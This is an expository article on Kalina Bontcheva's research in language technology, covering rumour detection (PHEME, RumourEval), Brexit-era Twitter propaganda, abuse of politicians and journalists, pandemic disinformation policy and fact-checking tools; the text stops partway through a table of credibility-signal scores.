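# Kalina Bontcheva's work on disinformation, language technology and marking AI-generated content

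## Text-analysis software and rumour detection, 1999 to 2019

Kalina Bontcheva is a computer scientist who builds text-analysis software and has used it to study how rumours, disinformation and abuse spread on social media. Bontcheva has worked at the University of Sheffield since 1999, is its Professor of Text Analysis, and is affiliated with its Centre for Freedom of the Media (CFOM). Bontcheva's team produced collections of labelled rumours that were among the first of their kind, according to *Truth and trust*, the university's case study of the research and its effects. A parliamentary inquiry into fake news cited Bontcheva's evidence, and UNESCO commissioned policy briefs on pandemic disinformation. In 2025 and 2026 Bontcheva chaired one of the two working groups that wrote the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

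Bontcheva works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that analyses and produces human language. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it, while disinformation is false content spread to deceive. In their survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017) define a rumour as a circulating claim that is still unverified when it is posted. A rumour may therefore be true, and they criticise some computing papers for using the word only for false claims. Veracity is whether the claim proves true, proves false or remains unverified. Stance is whether a post supports, denies, queries or only comments on the claim.

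### GATE and the trouble with tweets

Bontcheva has worked on GATE, the General Architecture for Text Engineering, since 1999, according to the Data Science Summer School's *Speaker Details* (2019). GATE is an open-source toolkit that lets researchers chain together components, each of which does one job on a text and passes the result to the next.

Text-analysis software can process a tweet, such as the invented "Boston flooded again, police say stay home", in several steps. A tokeniser splits it into words and punctuation marks. A part-of-speech tagger then labels "Boston" as a proper noun and "say" as a verb. Next, named-entity recognition finds names and sorts them into types such as person, place or organisation. GATE's component for this, ANNIE, identifies "Boston" as a place by looking words up in long lists of known names and applying patterns to the words around them.

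A linking component called YODIE then chooses which Boston is meant by comparing the candidates in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. It scores how closely the spelling matches, how well each candidate fits the surrounding words and other names nearby, and how often Wikipedia articles refer to it. With so few words to go on, the last score would probably determine the choice, so YODIE would pick the American city even if the writer lived in Boston, Lincolnshire.

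Tools like these were first developed on news articles. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (Derczynski, Maynard and colleagues, 2014), which Bontcheva co-wrote, cites typical accuracies of 85 to 90% for finding names in longer texts and 30 to 50% in tweets. In the study's own tests on one collection of tweets, ANNIE found 16% of the names and the best tool found about half.

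Missing capital letters are part of the reason. A widely used tool from Stanford found almost nine in ten names in news text, and only 4% after the researchers put every word into lower case. Garbling the spelling of many words lowered the share it found by only about four percentage points. But missing capitals cannot fully explain the problem, since only about 14% of the names in that collection of tweets were in lower case.

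Tweets also mention friends, bands and bars rather than the ministers and countries found in newspapers, and they give very little context. One tweet in the study greeted "Russian Navy" and mentioned "Lincoln Park after dark", which are both shades of nail varnish.

Retraining the part-of-speech tagger on tweets raised its accuracy from 74% to 89%, compared with 97% on news. But using tags from a Twitter-adapted tagger hardly changed how many names ANNIE found, and correcting slang and spelling beforehand raised another name-finder's overall score only from 49.1% to 49.3%.

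The University of Sheffield's profile *Professor Kalina Bontcheva* also lists early publications on generating text automatically, some of it tailored to the individual reader, and on semantic annotation, which links words in a document to entries in a formal map of concepts. Such systems needed examples labelled by people, so the team built GATE Teamware, a web tool for shared annotation, and studied crowdsourcing, in which many online workers each do small labelling jobs.

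The language of social media is messy, but hashtags, mentions, likes and networks of followers carry information that a news article lacks. The Sheffield team built this information into its analysis, which it later used to measure abuse of politicians. For rumours, replies proved the most useful additional information.

### PHEME and the replies to a rumour

Bontcheva conceived and led PHEME, an EU-funded project that ran from 2014 to 2016. It was among the first projects to look for computational ways to detect and track false or doubtful claims on social media. Bontcheva also coined the name. A "pheme" is a meme with information about its truthfulness attached, according to CFOM's *Professor Kalina Bontcheva* page.

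To gather examples of rumours as they spread, PHEME's researchers collected tweets about a breaking story while it unfolded, and annotators then picked out the ones that passed on something unverified. Researchers had usually started from a rumour they already knew, such as the claim that Barack Obama is Muslim, and searched for its keywords. Zubiaga and colleagues explain that PHEME's method catches rumours nobody would have thought to search for, but yields only a few tweets about each.

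*SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) describes the labelling of tweets about events such as the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris, the unrest in Ferguson and the Germanwings crash. The team kept tweets with many retweets, and journalists decided which were rumours. Where the journalists could find an official statement or other trustworthy evidence, they also marked the rumour as true or false; the rest stayed "unverified". The team then collected all the replies, including replies to replies, and paid crowd workers to label the stance of each.

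One thread began with a tweet stating that ISIS flags were on display during the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. One reply denied this, another asked how the writer knew (a query), and a third only linked to more news (a comment). Annotators found such labels hard to assign, agreeing on 81% of the tweets that started a thread but only 62% of the replies. A classifier trained on these labels also learns from that disagreement. Crowd workers did not judge veracity, which was sensible because earlier research in the survey suggests that they tend to call inaccurate claims true.

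The best early evidence that replies can indicate whether a rumour is true came from a 2010 study by Mendoza and colleagues, which the survey recounts. They labelled by hand the tweets about seven rumours that proved true and seven that proved false. More than 95% of the tweets about the true rumours affirmed them and 0.4% denied them. For the false rumours, 38% were denials and another 17% were questions. If that pattern held generally, software could flag rumours likely to be false by counting the denials.

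This pattern does not hold everywhere. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, tweets supporting three false rumours outnumbered tweets against them by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. PHEME's own analysis of nine events found that users, including news organisations, tend at first to support a rumour whether or not it is true, and move towards the truth only later. Zubiaga and colleagues explain the difference by noting that Mendoza's team counted tweets over a rumour's whole life, while the PHEME analysis covered early reactions. The explanation is fair, but it means that replies are least informative early on, when a warning would be most useful.

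### Four steps from post to verdict

The survey divides the task into four steps. In the first, detection, software reads a stream of posts and marks those that contain something unverified. One early system looked for tweets in which people asked things like "is this true?" and grouped similar ones, so it missed any rumour that nobody questioned. Zubiaga and colleagues favoured a method that reads an event's tweets in order and judges each new one in the context of the earlier ones, and this did better.

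The next step, tracking, collects other posts about the same rumour. For the rumour that Obama is Muslim, a tweet saying that he does seem to be Muslim is relevant, but one saying that he met some Muslims is not, even though the keywords match. When the survey appeared, nobody had studied tracking for newly emerging rumours.

The third step labels each post's stance towards the rumour. Lukasik, Bontcheva and colleagues (2016) built a classifier for this step in *Using Gaussian Processes for Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media*, aiming only to flag heavily disputed rumours as possibly false. The last step estimates the rumour's veracity from the posts, their stances and, where available, outside sources such as news sites. Some systems can skip steps. A system does not need to detect a rumour that has circulated for years, and it can skip stance labelling if it relies only on experts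 rather than public opinion.

The survey also distinguishes long-running rumours from those that emerge during breaking news. People discuss a long-running rumour in much the same words from year to year, so a classifier trained on old posts keeps working. A breaking story brings names and vocabulary that were not in the classifier's training data.

### RumourEval 2017 and 2019

Once they had labelled data, the PHEME researchers opened the last two steps to competition through RumourEval. It was part of SemEval, a series of contests in which organisers release data and research teams submit systems. In Task A, systems classified the stance of every post in a thread. In Task B, they predicted whether the rumour that started the thread was true or false and gave a confidence between 0 and 1, where 0 meant that nobody could tell.

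The 2017 teams trained their systems on 297 threads from eight events. The test had 28 threads, 20 from the same events and 8 about two new rumours, that Hillary Clinton had pneumonia and that the YouTuber Marina Joyce had been kidnapped. Eight teams entered task A. The winner, a system called Turing, labelled 78.4% of the posts correctly, compared with the 74.1% that answering "comment" every time would have scored. Turing followed each branch of a conversation in order, so its label for a reply took account of the earlier posts.

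The systems did worse on Task B. The best two of the five teams scored 0.536, while always giving the most common verdict scored 0.571. With 28 rumours, that gap is a single rumour, so it is weak evidence that the systems were worse than a fixed answer, but there is no sign that they were better. NileTMRG, one of the top two, was the only system to use the replies, through the proportions that supported, denied and queried the rumour. Its confidence scores were also the best of the five, which mildly supports PHEME's idea.

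Accuracy was a poor way to score task A because a system could do well by always choosing the most common label. Suppose a thread has 100 replies, made up of 70 comments, 12 supports, 10 queries and 8 denials. A system that always answers "comment" is right 70% of the time without distinguishing between the replies. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, is much lower. The F1 score for each class is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the system's answers with that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases that it finds. For comments, P is 0.70 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.82. The other three classes score 0, so macro F1 is about 0.21.

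For 2019 the organisers switched to macro F1 and added Reddit threads and tweets about natural disasters. Debunking sites such as Snopes replaced journalists on the team as the source of verdicts. In *RumourEval 2019*, the proposal for the contest, Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) had also planned to include Russian and Danish, but the contest stayed in English. Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues (2019), in *RumourEval 2019*, report that the number of submissions rose to 22.

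| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours with a verdict | 325 | 446, including those of 2017 |
| Posts with a stance label | about 5,600 | 8,574 |
| Main score | accuracy | macro F1 |
| Best stance score | 0.784 | 0.619 |
| Always answering "comment" | 0.741 | 0.223 |
| Best veracity score | 0.536 | 0.577 |
| Always the most common verdict | 0.571 | 0.224 |

The top two stance systems of 2019 built on GPT and BERT, early examples of models that learn from large amounts of general text before being trained for a particular task. The veracity winner, eventAI, combined several classifiers, used many features of the posts, and finished well ahead of the field. The next system entered on time scored 0.286, below the 0.336 that the organisers got by adapting the 2017 stance winner.

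Stance scores appear to fall between 2017 and 2019 only because the metric changed. In *Measuring What Counts*, Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020) rescored the 2017 entries, and the best system reached a macro F1 of 0.467. The 2019 score of 0.619 therefore looks like real progress, though it comes from a different test set.

They also found that the new measure, macro F1, had much the same weakness as the old one. Turing, the 2017 winner, had missed every denial. Under macro F1, a system called ECNU would have come first, though it caught only 1% of denials. Denials are rare, but they are among the most useful replies for judging a rumour. The 2018 proposal excluded comments from the average, but the final scoring included them.

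Scarton and colleagues recommend two other measures. One is the geometric mean of recall across the four classes, which drops to zero if a system misses any class completely. The other is a weighted score that favours recall and gives supports and denials 40% of the weight each, queries 15% and comments 5%. Both put NileTMRG first for 2017, up from fifth by accuracy, and eventAI first for stance in 2019, up from third. Scarton and colleagues chose the weights by hand. When they tried weights that one of the 2017 teams had used, first place went to a system that recognised only 6% of supporting replies, so part of the ranking depends on a judgement about how much each type of reply matters.

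There was no third edition. RumourEval ended after 2019, as *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

### Testing detectors on later rumours

A more basic problem concerned detection, the first of the four steps. Researchers usually took a fixed collection of posts, shuffled it, and set some aside for testing. Posts about one story then landed on both sides of the divide. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, repeated the exercise with the posts in order of date. They trained classifiers on the earliest 70% of rumours and of non-rumours, used the next 10% for tuning, and tested on the latest 20%. They did this for four popular datasets, one of them PHEME's and one from the Chinese platform Weibo. These are the macro F1 scores for BERT:

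| Dataset | Posts | Shuffled | Tested on the latest posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | about 740 | 0.879 | 0.528 |
| Twitter 16 | about 410 | 0.915 | 0.472 |
| PHEME | about 5,800 | 0.848 | 0.757 |
| Weibo | about 4,700 | 0.912 | 0.875 |

Rumours and non-rumours are equally common in the two small Twitter datasets, so guessing would score about 0.5. A detector that had seemed almost 90% reliable did no better than that on later posts. Scores fell less on the larger datasets. Even the scores on later posts may overstate how well BERT detects rumours, because its developers trained it after all four datasets had appeared, and its training data may have included some of the stories.

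Mu and colleagues point to near-copies as one cause. When the Twitter 15 posts were split at random, 23% of the test posts differed by only a few words from a post in the training data, compared with 2% when they were split by date. The random split put six versions of one tweet about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker in the training data and four in the test data, and BERT classified all four correctly.

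Near-copies cannot explain most of the drop, however. With the 35 near-copies removed from the shuffled test for Twitter 15, BERT still classifies 102 of the remaining 114 posts correctly, or 89%. The rest of the advantage must come from looser similarities, such as other posts about the same stories in different words. A further test on PHEME's data is consistent with this. The researchers held back one event at a time and trained on the others, and BERT scored 0.707, slightly below its result on later posts. Detectors seem to do worse on stories that were not in their training data, which is the normal situation in breaking news.

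In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), which they presented at a conference in 2024, Bontcheva and colleagues tested models that use information beyond the wording of the post. These models still struggled with rumours from a later date, and some did worse than random baselines. The researchers recommended that anyone who keeps using the old datasets clean them more thoroughly and improve the measures used to score their systems.

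## Political abuse, propaganda and the pandemic, 2015 to 2022

From the mid-2010s, Bontcheva's team increasingly used its software to measure whole debates rather than judge single rumours, covering the Brexit referendum of 2016 and then abuse of politicians and journalists. Individual mistakes matter less in a count over millions of tweets, as long as they are not all in the same direction. According to the University of Sheffield, BuzzFeed News published some of the early results, starting with an analysis of 3 million referendum tweets in December 2016.

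### The Brexit referendum on Twitter

Gorrell, Bakir and colleagues (2019), in *Partisanship, Propaganda and Post-Truth Politics*, analysed 13.2 million tweets that 1.8 million users sent in the month up to the vote. They inferred which side a user supported from 59 hashtags that declare an allegiance, and counted a hashtag only at the end of a tweet, since people also quote the other side's slogans to mock them. They checked the method against people who had publicly declared their vote in return for a flag on their profile picture. A single tweet ending in one of the hashtags identified a user's side correctly 94% of the time. Including the declared voters, the study had 208,113 leave voters and 270,246 remain voters.

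For each website, the researchers then compared how often the two camps linked to it. Some sites got more than 30 times as many links from one camp as from the other. Among these, tweets mentioned the leave sites about 389,000 times and the remain sites about 70,000 times. The remain sites were mostly sites that openly campaigned, while the leave sites included the Express, a national newspaper, and Breitbart, an American news site. Most links overall still went to mainstream news outlets with broader appeal.

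A lopsided ratio may be a sign of misleading content. Among British newspapers, it correlated at 0.92 with the number of press complaints the regulator upheld and at 0.84 with one-sided front pages. The Guardian ran many pro-remain articles, but leavers also linked to it, often to argue with it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers few newspapers and one person classified all the front pages.

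The study also compared two disputed campaign claims with the output of Russian-linked accounts:

| Referendum posts | Number |
|---|---|
| About the leave claim that the EU cost the UK £350 million a week | 32,755 |
| About the remain claim that Brexit would cost households £4,300 a year by 2030 | 2,404 |
| By Russia Today and Sputnik, including retweets of them | 7,103 |
| By Russian-linked accounts that Twitter had suspended | 3,200 |
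| By the Vote Leave campaign's account, including retweets of it | 234,966 |

The £350 million claim thus appeared in 4.6 times as many posts as the Russian state media accounted for, and 10.2 times as many as the suspended accounts sent. (The paper's abstract gives these ratios for two claims combined, but they come from this one alone.) The second ratio is a little unfair, because it counts everyone's posts about the claim but leaves out retweets of the suspended accounts' posts. Those retweets were probably few. About a quarter of the 3,200 tweets came from 45 accounts that tweeted mainly in German, which the team had found with BuzzFeed, and the most successful of those accounts' tweets got 15 retweets.

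People also post about claims they don't believe. More remainers (5,369) than leavers (4,950) tweeted images of the £350 million claim, and many of those remainers were presumably attacking it.

None of these figures measures exposure, since Twitter did not disclose how often a tweet appeared on someone's screen, and they are even weaker evidence of an effect on votes. In *Discerning Truth in the Age of Ubiquitous Disinformation* (2018), a series of posts on the team's blog, Bontcheva wrote that the team could not quantify any effect on voting from tweets alone. Bontcheva cited a poll as one possible indicator. In it, 9% of respondents named the National Health Service, where leave campaigners wanted to spend the £350 million, as the most important issue, but the poll cannot show whether the claim changed anyone's mind. The study does support the narrower conclusion that one misleading claim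 by British politicians took up far more of the Twitter debate than the Russian accounts then known.

A second part of the study examined nine million tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. In September 2014 its accounts invented an accident at an American chemical plant and sent prominent people 3,119 tweets about it, which earned a total of eight retweets. The agency's successes came from a few accounts with convincing personas, and flooding Twitter with messages seems to have achieved little by comparison. One such account posed as an unofficial voice of Tennessee Republicans. During a burst of activity in October 2016, 15 such accounts earned 98% of the retweets.

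### Abuse of politicians

The team compared abusive replies before two general elections in *Online Abuse of UK MPs in 2015 and 2017* (2018). For *Which politicians receive abuse?* (2020), Gorrell, Bakir and colleagues collected 3.5 million replies to candidates in the December 2019 election. They searched the replies for abuse with word lists and rules, partly because a trained classifier may raise more false alarms for some groups than for others, which would make comparisons between them unreliable.

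The lists contain 1,081 slurs and insults, 131 offensive words and 451 identity words such as "Muslim". A slur counts as abuse on its own, while a swear word counts only in combination, for example with an identity word. A further 53 rules exclude phrases such as "witch hunt" and identify the target of an insult. They use pronouns to distinguish "you idiot", which insults the politician, from "idiot like her", which insults someone else. "Idiot!" on its own counts as an insult to the politician.

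In *Toxic Online Discussions during the UK European Parliament Election Campaign* (2019), the team warned that its classifier could not reliably identify the target of abuse. Many abusive replies to Nigel Farage, the Brexit Party leader, actually attacked the prime minister or the Labour leader.

The rule-based detector was 80% accurate on comments from a 2012 insult-detection contest, with a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.47 and an F1 of 0.57. It therefore finds about half of the abuse, and the abuse it misses tends to use more complicated language. It would probably miss a reply such as "I know which train you take home", which many politicians would find worse than "idiot".

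These scores do not hold for the election. Together they imply that about 28% of the contest's comments were insults, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. It flagged only 4.46% of replies to candidates, so its error rates there must have differed, and the true share of abuse is unknown. Comparisons over time are safer because the team ran the same detector on both elections. The share it flagged rose from 3.27% in 2017 to 4.46% in 2019.

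Gorrell and colleagues use four factors to explain who receives abuse: prominence, events, engagement on Twitter and personal identity. Prominence accounts for most of the volume. Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn, the leaders of the two main parties, received 43% of all abusive replies. Abuse also made up a larger share of the replies to more prominent candidates, but the correlation was weak (0.10).

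Events and engagement often combine to increase abuse. Michael Gove, a Conservative minister, tried to take Johnson's place in a televised debate on climate change, then complained on Twitter that he had been refused. Abuse surged that night and again the next morning, when more people saw the tweet. Other cases fit this pattern less well. Among tweets with more than 100 abusive replies, the one with the highest percentage of abuse came from a new candidate who was only announcing that he was standing.

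On identity, the study compared men with all other candidates, nearly all of them women:

| Average share of replies | Men | Other candidates | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abuse | 1.28% | 0.96% | No |
| Political abuse | 0.11% | 0.07% | No |
| Sexist abuse | 0.02% | 0.04% | Yes |
| Racist abuse | 0.02% | 0.01% | No |

The averages are well below 4.46% because they give every candidate equal weight, and most candidates received little abuse. The only firm result is that men received half as much sexist abuse as women. The higher overall figure for men does, however, agree with significant results in the team's earlier studies. Part of the difference in sexist abuse may come from vocabulary. English has insults specific to women, such as "witch", with few equivalents for men, so sexism against women is easier to find with a word list.

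Conservative candidates received more abuse of any kind (1.9% against 1.14%), more political abuse (0.22% against 0.08%) and more sexist abuse (0.05% against 0.03%), all significant differences. The researchers suggest this may reflect Twitter's left-leaning population. Other researchers still disagree about whether abuse differs between male and female politicians, and *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* (2024) cites studies on both sides.

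MPs who stood down in 2019 had received more abuse over the previous year than those who stood again, and several gave abuse as a reason for leaving. But 27 of the 76 had also quarrelled with, resigned from or otherwise broken with their party, and those disputes could have caused both the abuse and the departures.

During the first months of the pandemic, the ministers who drew the most attention over COVID-19 received less abuse than usual. *MP Twitter Abuse in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) reports a correlation of −0.52 between COVID-related attention and abuse from February to late May. The public mood worsened in May over a journey that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, made during lockdown. In *Vindication, Virtue and Vitriol*, Farrell, Gorrell and Bontcheva (2020) found that money worries drew many replies but little abuse, while criticism of the authorities drew more abuse.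 By the end of the year, abuse had reached 5.4% of replies, the highest level since the team's figures began in 2015, according to *MP Twitter Engagement and Abuse Post-first COVID-19 Lockdown in the UK* (2021).

### Women journalists in "The Chilling"

UNESCO's book-length study *The Chilling* (2022) extended this work to journalists. Julie Posetti of the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) led it, and Bontcheva co-wrote its two case studies based on large collections of posts, one on Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, and the other on Carole Cadwalladr, a British investigative reporter. Together they cover 2.5 million posts, according to *New report reveals link between online and offline violence against women journalists* (2022), and the wider study draws on the experiences of nearly 1,100 journalists.

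Most of the posts concern Cadwalladr. ICFJ (2024) counts nearly 2.1 million English-language tweets about her between December 2019 and January 2021, of which the software identified 10,400 as clearly abusive. That is only one tweet in 200, but it averages about 25 a day for more than thirteen months. The researchers also interviewed Cadwalladr and two people at the newspapers about her experience of the abuse and how the employer responded.

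In *Maria Ressa*, Posetti, Maynard and Bontcheva warn readers that the abuse of Ressa included references to sexual violence and gendered profanity. Posetti, Shabbir and colleagues call the abuse of Cadwalladr "networked gaslighting". Gaslighting means leading someone to doubt their own judgement, and it was networked because many accounts took part. A word list would catch the profanity far more easily than the gaslighting, which can consist of polite-looking posts. The count of 10,400 is therefore best read as a minimum for abuse in the wider sense, including gaslighting.

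### Sorting pandemic falsehoods

In March 2020 UNESCO commissioned Posetti and Bontcheva to write two policy briefs on what they called the "disinfodemic". The first sorts COVID-19 disinformation into nine themes and four formats, and responses to it into ten classes, according to UNESCO's *Disinfodemic* (2020). The second assesses those responses.

The team also tried to automate the sorting. In *Classification Aware Neural Topic Model for COVID-19 Disinformation Categorisation*, Song, Petrak and colleagues (2020) labelled false claims by hand and built a model called CANTM. It assigns each claim to one of the hand-made categories while also finding topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Finding topics is useful in a pandemic because new subjects keep appearing that don't yet have a category.

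CANTM is less ambitious than PHEME's rumour systems because it sorts false claims by subject and does not decide whether a claim is false. Song and colleagues wanted to help fact-checkers focus on the most damaging kinds of falsehood and help governments target their health messages. Putting a claim in the wrong category wastes some effort but does not silence anyone.

Bontcheva joined a government round table with social media companies in November 2020. The round table led to an agreement with Facebook, Twitter and Google on limiting vaccine disinformation, according to the University of Sheffield.

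### Automated moderation and free expression

By then, Bontcheva had been advising politicians on automated detection for three years. In December 2017 she told MPs that software could judge a rumour's veracity with 85 to 90% accuracy and label stance with about 80%, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017). Accuracy dropped by about 10% on an unfamiliar topic, but ten labelled examples restored it.

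The veracity figures the MPs heard were optimistic, given that no system at RumourEval earlier that year did better than always choosing the most common verdict. Bontcheva did explain that the main difficulty was gathering all the posts about one rumour, and that judgements improve as evidence accumulates.

When asked whether platforms should adopt these methods, Bontcheva replied that the team's software was freely available and asked the companies to share more data. When Twitter suspended the 45 accounts that the team and BuzzFeed had found, the researchers lost the chance to study how the accounts operated. Bontcheva did not call for automatic removal. The other witness, Samantha Bradshaw of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned that treating platforms as publishers could chill free speech.

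In a blog post of March 2018, Bontcheva recommended that software assist the people who decide which posts to remove. Bontcheva considered wrongly removing genuine posts worse than missing false ones, and called such removals "effectively censorship through artificial intelligence". Twitter handled about 6,000 tweets a second, so a system with 90% accuracy would mislabel 600 every second, or about 52 million a day. Errors also build up when one algorithm feeds another. If two steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

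The following year Bontcheva and three researchers from EU DisinfoLab, a group that investigates disinformation, wrote a study for the European Parliament on automated ways to tackle disinformation. Alaphilippe, Gizikis and colleagues (2019) reviewed the threats and the technical and legal responses to them, and discussed how hard it is to evaluate whether those responses work. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Automated tackling of disinformation: Major challenges ahead* (2019) is a brief on the study's policy options.

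Introducing the study, Kritikos (2019), of the same service, argued that "fake news" is too vague a notion to prevent arbitrary interpretation, so automated systems may restrict free expression and give a few central bodies more control over what people can publish. Greater accuracy would not remove this objection. A human moderator can correct mistakes by restoring genuine posts, but someone still has to write the rule that tells the moderator what counts as disinformation.

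The fullest reply is *Balancing Act*, Bontcheva and Posetti's September 2020 report for a commission set up by UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. It divides responses to disinformation into 11 types, one of which is identifying it. Its 23-step tool helps readers assess a response, including its effect on freedom of expression. A company could use the tool to examine an automated filter before switching it on.

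This makes decisions more careful, but it does not remove the vagueness. *Balancing Act* defines disinformation as false or misleading content with potentially harmful consequences, whatever the intent. That covers honest mistakes as well as lies, and someone still has to judge what is harmful. A government that wants to silence its critics can also ignore the tool.

The stronger part of the reply is that removing posts is only one way to respond to disinformation. The second UNESCO brief, as summarised on The CI Global's *Disinfodemic* page, describes the fight against COVID-19 disinformation as "not a call to suppress the pluralism of information and opinion", and stresses the need for evidence-based information. From June 2020, Bontcheva's team worked with First Draft, a network of journalists, news organisations and platforms, and measured "data deficits", subjects on which people look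 for information but find little that is reliable, so that journalists could fill the gaps.

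## Tools for fact-checkers and research on AI-written disinformation, 2018 to 2026

PHEME tried to estimate whether a rumour was true, and detectors of that kind did badly on new stories. In Bontcheva's next two projects, the software only gathered what journalists needed for a check and left the verdict to them. WeVerify ran from 2018 to 2021 and vera.ai from 2022 to 2025, according to Media & Learning's *vera.ai*. Bontcheva was scientific director of both, and the partners included the news agency AFP and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

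### The verification plugin and its assistant

The best-known product of these projects is a free browser extension that grew out of an earlier EU project called InVID and has about 20 tools. A journalist who doubts a video can break it into still frames and search for each frame on several search engines. If a clip said to show today's flood turns up in a post from six years ago, the journalist knows that the footage is old. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, also lists a tool for archiving disinformation and a detector for cloned voices. It warns that some of the Twitter features may have stopped working since the platform changed its rules on data access.

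The extension's newer assistant runs many checks from a single link. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* that a server extracts the page's text, images, videos and links and returns them to the extension, which queries several separate services. One service searches for earlier fact-checks, using the first 100 characters of the text in place of a headline, and another compares a longer stretch of the text. The assistant also looks up the site, and every site the page links to, in lists of unreliable sources and known fact-checkers. On social media it looks up the individual account, because a warning about all of X would be useless.

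The assistant labels the stance of the top ten comments on a YouTube video and of their replies. This reuses PHEME's idea, but the software now only shows journalists which commenters dispute the video and does not predict whether it is true. The extension's code is public, but Sheffield keeps the server's code private.

Tommaso Caselli, a language technology researcher at Groningen, argued in a 2026 keynote that a "troubling gap" has opened between this research's technical progress and its effect on society. He thinks the field favours small benchmark gains over the needs of journalists and fact-checkers, according to Fernández-Pichel, Petrocchi and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of ROMCIR 2026*.

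The plugin has more than 140,000 users. Of 72 people who filled in a questionnaire at the fact-checkers' main annual conference, 44 used the tool often or very often. Respondents rated the assistant 3.56 out of 5, between "average" and "good". The developers watched professionals check real items, and added pop-ups explaining each classifier after users asked for help with the results.

This is good evidence that people use the plugin, but weak evidence that it helps them. Many respondents worked for large news organisations, including AFP, which helps to build the plugin. The 140,000 figure covers users of the whole extension, and some may use it for the image search and never open the language tools. Caselli wants researchers to measure outcomes, such as whether people give up false beliefs, which a count of users can't show.

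### Finding an earlier debunk in another language

A fact-checker can save hours if a colleague abroad has already checked the same claim. For example, an English tweet claimed on 3 July 2020 that Bill Gates was launching implantable chips to track COVID-19, but a French debunk had been online since 13 May. In *Breaking Language Barriers with MMTweets*, Singh, Scarton and colleagues (2023) built a dataset to test whether software can find existing debunks in other languages.

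MMTweets contains 1,600 tweets in Hindi, English, Portuguese and Spanish, mostly about COVID-19, and 30,452 debunks in 11 languages. In 43% of the matching pairs, the tweet and the debunk are in different languages.

The best system works in two stages. First, a language model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, whatever their language, converts the tweet and every debunk into lists of numbers, and the software keeps the 20 debunks closest to the tweet. A second model then processes the tweet together with each of the 20 and reorders them. This allows a finer comparison but would take far too long for all 30,452 debunks.

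The figure below is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all the test tweets. A tweet scores 1 if the first relevant debunk is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

| Language of the tweet | Keyword search after translation | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.320 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| Portuguese | 0.723 | 0.822 | 0.887 |
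| English | 0.706 | 0.780 | 0.814 |
| Spanish | 0.648 | 0.670 | 0.804 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.724 | 0.795 |

Hindi scores improve the most over keyword search but are still the lowest. Singh and colleagues suspect that the different script and the local subjects of the tweets lower the scores. The search also returns debunks of similar but different claims. For a claim about crocodiles in the flooded streets of Hyderabad, the top results were debunks about crocodiles in Mumbai, Bengaluru and Florida. When the researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for the second stage, the average score was 0.766 and the search was slower.

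These scores probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers took the tweets from fact-checkers' articles, so every tweet had a matching debunk. Most posts that a journalist sees have none, and the correct result for those is an empty list. To handle this, the assistant hides matches below a set score, but MMTweets doesn't test how well that works.

Timing also limits the benefit. The debunk predated the tweet in 22% of cases, by a median of 76 days. In the rest, a search when the tweet was posted would have found no debunk, though later searches could still have caught later copies.

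Making the dataset took a lot of human work, including judgements on 4,594 pairs of claims. The group's UTDRM method, also from 2023, trains retrieval models without labelled pairs, which should make it easier to add languages.

### Community Notes

Retrieving debunks is useful only if people write them. In early 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme and adopt Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate corrections. X shows a note under a post only if enough raters find it helpful and their past ratings suggest that they hold different views.

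Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, including Bontcheva, analysed 1.8 million notes in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). Raters agreed, for or against, on only 11.5% of them. The rest had too few ratings or too little variety among the raters. In about 69% of cases where a post had several notes, they conflicted on whether it was misleading. The most active 10% of writers produced 58% of all notes, although monthly figures show the work has become more evenly spread since late 2023.

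The study's main figure for delay is an average of 65.7 hours between a post and its first published note. The median is 15.3 hours, because a minority of very late notes raises the average. Even a 15-hour delay misses the first hours, when many posts spread fastest.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues were surprised to find that posts were more likely to end up with a published note when contributors had objected that they were mere opinion and needed no note (13.9% against 4.9%). They conclude that the system rewards debate. They also mention another explanation, which seems at least as likely, that controversial posts attract more notes and more raters, and therefore more objections and more published notes.

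Platforms with Community Notes still need fact-checkers. About a third of notes cite a fact-checking source, according to earlier research reported in the study. A platform that stops paying for fact-checks may therefore also weaken its notes.

### Persuasion, framing and credibility signals

When no one has debunked a claim, a journalist can still examine how the text is written. The assistant marks five credibility signals, which are features that help a reader judge how far to trust a text. Several of its classifiers derive from the group's entry in a 2023 SemEval contest on news articles. The group entered another SemEval contest in 2024, on persuasion in memes, and in 2025 it published a comparison of persuasion techniques in disinformation on different subjects.

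Framing is the angle from which a text presents its subject. An article on migration might treat it as a matter of economics, crime or fairness. Persuasion techniques include attacks on someone's reputation, loaded wording and oversimplified causes. Milner and colleagues report these scores, most of them averaged over several languages:

| Signal | What the classifier distinguishes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
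| Framing | Nine frames | 0.60 (macro) |
| Genre | Reporting, opinion and satire | 0.49 (macro) |
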